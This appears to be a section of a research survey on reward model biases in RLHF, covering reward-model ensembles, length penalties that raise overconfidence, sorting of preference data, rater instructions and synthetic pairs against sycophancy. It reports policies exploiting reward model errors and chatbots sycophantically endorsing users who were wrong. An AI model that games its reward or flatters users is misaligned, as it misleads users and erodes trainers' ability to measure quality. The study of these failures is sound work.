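A common defense against exploitation is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Write each model's error on an answer as $s + u_i$, where $s$ is the part that all the models share and $u_i$ is particular to model $i$. If the $u_i$ are independent with mean zero, the average of $k$ models has the error

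$$s + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} u_i$$

and the variance of the second term falls in proportion to $1/k$. The first term does not change. If five reward models give length the weights 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, their average gives it a weight of 0.10, and the policy still moves five standard deviations at $\beta = 0.02$.

In experiments with reinforcement learning and with selection among sampled answers, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023, *Helping or Herding?*) found that policies optimized against one reward model often did not score higher under another trained on the same data. Some of the errors the policies exploited were therefore specific to one model. Ensembles of reward models reduced this exploitation, and they worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when the members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, presumably because separately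 pretrained models share fewer errors. Some exploits survived even in the more varied ensembles because every member made similar mistakes.

Ensemble members trained on the same comparisons may all learn the same shortcut, so a mistake they share is not necessarily rater bias. Eisenstein and colleagues show that the surviving exploits do not come from chance in a single training run.

*UMM-RM* (2025) describes later variants, including several output layers on one shared network and a single model made by averaging the parameters of several. Sharing a network takes less compute, but it probably makes the ensemble members share more errors. Other methods treat disagreement among the members as a sign that a score is unreliable, so they would miss a preference for length that every member had learned.

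### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

If scale and averaging leave a small weight on length, a developer can subtract it. Lamparth and colleagues argue that this can make the policy worse in some other respect, which they call reward bias substitution. Suppose another feature has covariance $c$ with length in the starting policy's answers. By the mean-shift formula, removing a length weight of $w$ changes that feature's average by $-cw/\beta$, even though its own weight in the reward stays the same. At $\beta = 0.02$, removing a length weight of 0.1 raises the average of a feature whose covariance with length is $-0.1$ by half a standard deviation.

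Sycophancy may be such a feature. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight chatbots to posts by Reddit users whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the chatbot and the post. When the researchers instead asked the chatbots for a simple verdict, the difference in length was small and could have been due to chance. The link depends on how one measures sycophancy, but in open-ended advice, a reward for brevity could also reward siding with the user, because it takes more words to explain to someone why they were wrong.

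They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model to see whether a length penalty has side effects. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score. They ran each setting four times with $\beta = 0.02$, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt.

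| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, free-form questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but the policy also became more confident and less accurate, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels in the runs without a penalty, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the decline. Lamparth and colleagues attribute it to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which takes extra words.

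Sycophancy did not change significantly, so this experiment does not confirm what the Reddit answers suggested. The loss of accuracy may not mean that one bias replaced another, because a model that writes less has less room to work out an answer. A milder penalty might have avoided the loss. The experiment used only one policy and one reward model, so it is hard to know how common the effect is.

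The mean-shift formula greatly overestimates the change in this experiment. With a penalty of 8 points per 100 tokens and $\beta = 0.02$, the ideal policy would multiply an answer's odds by about 55 for every token it saved. Answers should have shrunk to almost nothing, but they lost only 34 tokens. Training for 600 steps evidently stopped far short of the optimum, and GRPO usually rescales rewards before using them, which weakens the penalty. The shift of five standard deviations in the earlier example is therefore what training would approach if it continued, and an ordinary run may cover only a small part of that distance.

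### Why fixed test pairs cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on a fixed set of test answers is enough to determine whether a correction to a reward model has worked. They construct four starting policies and keep everything else the same, including the test answers, the original and corrected reward models, and the true reward. Optimizing the first policy against the corrected reward model succeeds without side effects. Optimizing the second also succeeds, but with a side effect on another feature. With the third, optimization replaces one bias with another without any gain, and with the fourth, it lowers the true reward. Each test score is the same in all four cases, even if it is calculated using the true reward.

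The covariances explain why this is possible. Suppose a developer removes a length weight of 0.1 and trains at $\beta = 0.02$. Compared with training without the correction, this lowers final average quality by one unit if length and quality have a covariance of 0.2 in the starting policy's answers, and raises it by one unit if the covariance is −0.2. The developer can't tell which case applies from test answers written by other chatbots.

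This result shows what can happen but not how often it does. It also depends on the test answers coming from a source other than the policy, as they do in the usual reward model benchmarks. A developer who tested the reward model on the policy's own answers could estimate the covariances and get some warning, at least while training stayed close to the starting point.

A second limitation, which applies even when the policy is fixed, is that most benchmarks record only which answer scores higher. Doubling every score leaves these rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving $\beta$, so it doubles every shift.

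The problem has already affected published corrections. Lamparth and colleagues retested a method by Huang and colleagues that estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. That correlation was measured across answers to different prompts, whereas best-of-N sampling chooses among answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four modern reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. On the mathematics problems of GSM8K, all five favored longer answers after the correction. Lamparth and colleagues also retested the linear correction by Fein and colleagues, which still improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models.

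They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases of this kind. In five, true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the retests. Twelve others measured the optimized policy and found an improvement, but did not report what happened to the other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true reward. Most of these corrections may well have worked, but none of the works had enough evidence to establish that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

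To supply the missing evidence, a developer has to optimize a policy against the reward model with and without the correction, then compare true reward and every other unwanted feature in the two sets of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this comparison would be enough. It is demanding because it requires an independent measure of quality, and it covers only the features on the developer's list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and starting from at least two policies with different origins.

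### Checking a scaling curve on optimized answers

The same reasoning applies to studies of scale, because enlarging a reward model changes its weights much as a deliberate correction does. A study may find that the length weight falls from 0.2 to 0.1 on fixed test pairs. But if developers respond to the better reward model by halving $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.05, the policy's answers lengthen by two standard deviations with either reward model. Keeping $\beta$ the same doesn't make the comparison fair, because larger reward models tend to spread their scores more widely, and the same $\beta$ then allows more optimization.

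If the measured bias falls with scale on fixed pairs of answers, that is therefore a reason to run a further test. Researchers would optimize the same policy against reward models of several sizes, stop each run at the same KL divergence, and measure length, agreement with false claims, confidence and accuracy in the resulting answers. If the bias is shrinking in a way that matters, policies trained against larger reward models should show less of the length and agreement that accuracy doesn't justify.

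Wang and colleagues did part of this for length. Their larger and longer-trained reward models selected shorter answers from 256 samples, which is evidence that the decline survives some optimization. But picking the best of 256 samples gives a KL divergence of only about 4.5 from the starting policy, and reinforcement learning often goes much further. Wang and colleagues also didn't measure agreement or confidence in the selected answers. If endorsing a user takes fewer words than correcting one, as it did in the Reddit answers, the shorter answers could have been more sycophantic.

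## What more preference data can and cannot fix

A developer with $50,000 could buy about 100,000 human preference labels at 50 cents each. *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a study from Skywork AI (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reports prices of $0.10 to $0.70 per label. The same money could instead pay for fewer labels from people who check facts, for sorting existing labels, or for comparisons written to correct a particular bias.

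### More labels of the same kind

More labels from the same raters reduce sampling error but don't remove the raters' bias. In the linear worked example, suppose the network measures quality exactly and has only two weights to learn. With 100,000 comparisons, its weight on length would have a standard error of about 0.006. Another $50,000 would double the dataset and reduce the standard error to 0.004. If the raters' bias toward length is 0.1, the learned weight stays close to 0.1 with either dataset.

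A real network has much more to learn, so extra labels keep helping for longer, especially with rare kinds of comparison. But the benefit of each additional label falls quickly. Aouad and colleagues fitted a logarithmic law to simulated raters. If it also held for people, going from 100,000 comparisons to a million would cost $450,000 and raise the attainable reward by about 10%.

Liu and colleagues found even less benefit from adding unsorted data. In an early version of their project, 12 million extra pairs did not raise a reward model's average benchmark score above its starting point. Differences in the data may explain why 15 million forum votes did improve Wang and colleagues' reward models on adversarial tests. Those votes came from readers of one moderated family of sites, while Liu and colleagues' pairs came from more than 40 public datasets, and over 99% contained text written by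 language models. Liu and colleagues' benchmark average also can't show whether the reward model's treatment of length or agreement changed.

### Choosing among existing labels

The same pool became useful after Liu and colleagues sorted it. They collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. They began with a small, good-quality dataset and improved it over eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on labels from language models, then tested it on labels that people had verified.

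They used the test results to decide which pairs to label next. If the reward model chose the wrong answer in a verified pair, they retrieved the eight most similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If it gave the right answer a probability $p$ above one half, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, so four when $p$ was 0.6 and one when it was 0.9. Several language models then labeled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-verified pairs as examples.

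These rounds produced about a million pairs, and automatic checks sorted the rest. A pair kept its label if the current reward model agreed with it. Otherwise, the language models decided. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, provided another check.

With sorted data, benchmark scores rose as the dataset grew. About 290,000 sorted pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter reward model to beat the best earlier open one, which had 70 billion parameters. When the researchers also trained on some of the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, the final 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels on those pairs had apparently favored the worse answer, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

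Sorting can therefore reduce both random label mistakes and rater bias, if the people and models doing the checking don't share the bias. It is also fairly cheap. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, or about 2% of those kept. In a sample budget, Liu and colleagues assume that a human label costs 50 cents and a language model label costs 5 cents, so $50,000 would buy 50,000 human labels and 500,000 model labels.

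The resulting reward models were harder to mislead with style. RM-Bench is a benchmark that varies style separately from content. In some pairs both answers have the same style, and in others the worse answer has the more attractive style. The table compares accuracy on these two kinds of pair.

| Reward model | Training pairs | Same style (%) | Worse answer more attractive (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
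| Earlier Skywork, Llama 8B | 80,000 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 24.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 26 million | 95.0 | 86.5 | 8.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 26 million | 78.0 | 54.8 | 23.2 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 1.7B | 26 million | 83.4 | 59.7 | 23.7 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 4B | 26 million | 84.7 | 67.9 | 16.8 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 26 million | 85.7 | 70.1 | 15.6 |

The two Llama models are the same size, so the improvement from the first row to the second comes from the data or the training procedure. The new dataset was larger and better sorted, and the comparison can't separate these effects. The four Qwen models were trained on the same 26 million pairs, so they are useful evidence about the effect of model size. Style lowered the scores of the two larger ones less, but the largest still lost about 16 points.

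Sorting can also strengthen a bias. Suppose the original labels favor the longer of two equally good answers in 60 pairs out of 100, and the reward model used for checking always picks the longer one. It approves those 60 labels and sends the other 40 pairs to the language models. If the language models also choose the longer answer 60% of the time, they reverse 24 of the 40 labels, and the sorted data favor the longer answer in 84 pairs out of 100. The reward model trained on human-verified labels would catch this only if the people who verified them didn't share the preference.

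Good benchmark scores don't rule out such problems. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork reward models from this series, and all three penalized verbose correct solutions and sometimes favored answers that agreed with users who were wrong.

### Better-informed raters and different instructions

Rater bias falls if the raters change or if the same raters judge differently. Better information can help raters rely less on length or agreement as a clue to quality. In the worked example, if access to a search engine reduces the noise variance in a rater's estimate of quality from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight on length falls from 0.15 to 0.04.

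Checked labels cost more, but the trade can still be worthwhile. Suppose each one costs $2, so the $50,000 buys 25,000 of them instead of 100,000 quick ones. The standard error of the length weight roughly doubles, from 0.006 to 0.011, while the inherited weight falls by 0.11. (This assumes that the preference came from poor information. A search engine won't help with raters who simply enjoy long answers.)

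Liu and colleagues tested whether better-informed annotators produce more useful labels. The same annotators labeled three comparable sets of answer pairs, with different information for each set. The reward model started with an average score of 71.0. It gained 0.4 points from labels based only on the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 when annotators also had a description of the task and guidance on how to judge it, and 3.2 when they also had search engines, language models, and rules for using them. The three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points in an earlier check, so the 0.4-point gain could be due to chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that.

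In a further test, people working without language-model tools agreed with the project's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. People using language models and retrieved examples reached 93% and 84%. The comparison is biased toward this full method, because the verified labels came from a similar procedure. The researchers also warn that their guidelines leave annotators less freedom and may miss minority preferences. Neither test measured response length or agreement with the user, so the extra information may have corrected other mistakes.

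The question put to raters can matter even when they all have the same goal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a simple driving game. A vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these values, then compared short sections of two routes. One section might earn more points while the other made better progress toward the destination, so a participant could judge by immediate points or by the quality of the driver's decisions.

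The researchers tried to steer participants toward one of these standards. Showing participants a standard's value for each path, or training them to calculate it, shifted their choices toward that standard. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which path participants preferred, shifted choices toward immediate points. Asking which path reflected "better decision-making" shifted choices in the intended direction, but that shift could have been due to chance.

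The study also shows how instructions can fail. When participants trained on one game and then judged another, training them to count immediate points still affected their choices, but training them to judge decision quality had no clear effect. The researchers suspect that the calculations tired participants. In a version of the game with random events, one reworded question significantly shifted choices toward an unintended standard. Participants trained to count immediate points did so more consistently, but a reward model fitted to their choices under that standard produced worse behavior than one fitted to the untrained group's choices.

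The training and wording experiments had only nine or ten participants per group, and none of the tasks involved language. They show that a developer can change labels without changing what people want, but not how much a new instruction would reduce flattery.

More direct evidence comes from language models used as raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter Llama policies on scores from an automated judge, which was instructed to either emphasize or suppress values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. After 1,000 steps, policies trained under the emphasizing instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained under the suppressing ones. Values chosen at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

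Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend collecting human data from more representative groups of raters, with prompts chosen for diversity. Copying Community Alignment's method may not reproduce its low preference for agreement, which could come partly from its prompts and answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also recommend checking the labels on valid and invalid claims separately, then reweighting the two sets in training. Reweighting takes little effort, but it can't help if the labels on invalid claims favor agreement.

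### Comparisons written for the purpose

Ordinary data collection is an expensive way to obtain rare comparisons. If one comparison in 500 is between a response that corrects a false claim and one that endorses it, a developer paying 50 cents per label spends $250 for each such comparison. A thousand of them would cost $250,000. Writing them deliberately would cost far less, even at several dollars each.

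Bharadwaj and colleagues used this approach to correct the biases they had measured in reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, such as vagueness, and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to include it. They kept the original chosen answer as the preferred one, so the new pairs needed no human labels. They made 500 to 1,000 pairs for each feature and trained existing reward models on them.

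Averaged over the five features, the reward models' disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The gap between how often models and people chose the answer with more of the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Both measures varied widely between features. RewardBench scores hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose it (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points) | 95% interval for change in disagreement |
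|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Disagreement fell on average only because of improvements on vagueness and jargon, and it rose across the other features combined. The reward models chose the longer answer less often, which brought them closer to the human rate of 34%, but they may not have become better at recognizing which longer answers people preferred. On sycophancy, they had already chosen the agreeable answer slightly less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. These estimates come from 100 test pairs per feature, so small effects in either direction are possible.

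In all the new pairs, the answer with added length or agreement loses, so a reward model can fit them by penalizing agreement even when the user is right. The longer answer was also worse before it was lengthened, so a reward model that already recognizes its lower quality will score the pair correctly and learn little about length. Pairs of equally good answers would isolate length better, and the training data should also include cases where the longer or more agreeable answer is better.

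Wei and colleagues built this balance into synthetic data for training chatbots without a reward model. They converted examples from 17 public language datasets into true or false claims, such as that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true, so the user's opinion did not help predict it.

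After training on new data that contained no opinion questions, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated users' views on such questions 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also stopped endorsing false sums when a user endorsed them. The 8-billion-parameter model got worse and agreed with the false sums every time.

Wei and colleagues suggest that the smallest model couldn't distinguish true claims from false ones, so the correct answer would have seemed to match or contradict the user's opinion at random. They had tried to prevent this by removing the claims that each model got wrong when no opinion was given. The 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the false sums was close to perfect with this step, but the model behaved erratically without it. For the smallest model, the step may have failed because many of its correct answers were lucky guesses.

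The extra training took 20 minutes on 64 of Google's TPU chips for the 8-billion-parameter model and six hours on 512 chips for the 540-billion-parameter one, or about 21 and 3,072 chip-hours. A developer could use the same design for a reward model by pairing a response that agrees with a claim with one that corrects it, and marking the agreeing response as better only when the claim is true. But the smallest model's failure suggests that such pairs can't compensate for capacity error, since a network that can't tell false claims from true ones can't learn to treat them differently.

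Labeling answers as true or false also requires the developer to know the truth. For example, someone has to judge whether a user was wrong to read a partner's messages, and that person's bias enters the data. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. If answers that agree with the user tend to be shorter, pairs that penalize length may reward agreement, as in the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe.

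### Whether a large and diverse dataset corrects itself

A sufficiently large and diverse dataset may contain the correcting examples without these measures. This is plausible for length, since shorter answers already win thousands of comparisons in common datasets, and for false claims that raters can check. In both cases, the network must also be able to recognize which answer is better.

The argument fails when the labels on the relevant pairs favor the wrong answer. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data, raters favored the more agreeable answer to an invalid moral claim by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and disfavored it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. A mixture would need about ten such Community Alignment pairs for each Arena pair to bring the average margin to zero. Even that ratio is optimistic, because the 2.3-point margin could be due to chance. If the true margin is zero, no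 mixture of the two datasets removes the preference.

Another drawback of mixing datasets is that a reward model may learn to score answers differently depending on which source they resemble, so a balanced average doesn't guarantee balanced scores on a new chatbot's answers. Liu and colleagues noticed in early experiments that mixing opposite preferences tended to make reward models rely on superficial patterns such as text format, but they had not studied this closely enough to include it among their main results. They also compared public preference collections and found no visible gain from combining them all, which gave an average benchmark score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single collection.

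Larger and more diverse datasets therefore help when they include the missing comparisons, when most raters judge those comparisons as the developer would, and when the network can detect what separates the answers. Before buying more data, a developer can check whether most raters share its judgment by collecting several judgments on each pair in a small, relevant sample. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid raters $1 per judgment, so three judgments on each of 100 pairs cost about $300.

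### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Existing studies usually change the raters, the data and the model together, or they do not measure the raters' preference on matched answers. An experiment could avoid both problems by collecting 300,000 comparisons under one labeling protocol, for about $150,000. Researchers would train reward models on nested subsets of 3,000, 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 pairs, using at least four model sizes from one pretrained family. They would repeat some runs with different random orderings of the data to measure how much the results vary by chance.

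The same raters would judge a set of test pairs that no reward model trains on. For length, each pair would contain two answers of equal quality, with some pairs short and others long. Fein and colleagues' method of expanding a correct solution works for mathematics, and people could check the expanded answers for new mistakes. For agreement, the pairs would cover valid, invalid and contested claims, using grades like those of Bhattacharjee and colleagues. The test would use the same questions for every reward model, including those the model gets wrong without a hint.

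To cover flattery of the raters themselves, the researchers should first ask the raters what they believe, then write some of the test prompts around those beliefs. A second group, with time and tools to check facts, would judge the same pairs. Its choices would be an imperfect estimate of what the developer wants, especially on moral questions.

Comparing the raters' choices with the better-informed group's would answer part of the question before anyone trained a reward model. Suppose the raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, and the better-informed group chooses it 50% of the time. The five-point difference estimates rater bias. With 5,000 judgments from each group, the standard error of the difference would be about one point if the judgments were independent. At $1 each, the judgments would cost $10,000.

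The researchers would then compare these rates with the average probability that each reward model assigns to the longer answer. A small reward model might assign it 65%. If this falls to 55% as the model and dataset grow, the 10-point drop was estimation error and the remaining preference for length came from the raters. If it stays at 65%, the reward model is still relying on a shortcut that these data don't correct. If the raters choose the longer answer 50% of the time and the reward model falls to 50%, the whole preference was estimation error. Comparing agreement in the same way would require separate curves for valid and invalid claims.

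In the other half of the experiment, a second group of raters could relabel 30,000 of the same training pairs under a new protocol, with new instructions and better tools. Since the prompts and answers would be identical, any difference between reward models trained on the two sets of labels would come from the raters or the protocol. To separate these, the researchers could randomly assign raters from one pool to the two protocols.

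Finally, they would optimize two different starting policies against some of the reward models, to the same KL divergence. They would then check the answers for length, agreement and quality, with the better-informed group as judges. Because this step is expensive, they could limit it to the smallest and largest reward models trained on the smallest and largest datasets, under each protocol where labels are available.

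A developer could use the results to decide what to pay for next. If the reward model's preference is still falling toward the raters' rate at 300,000 pairs, more of the same labels may be worth the price. If it has already reached that rate and the better-informed group disagrees with the raters, the developer should spend the money on improving the labeling protocol.
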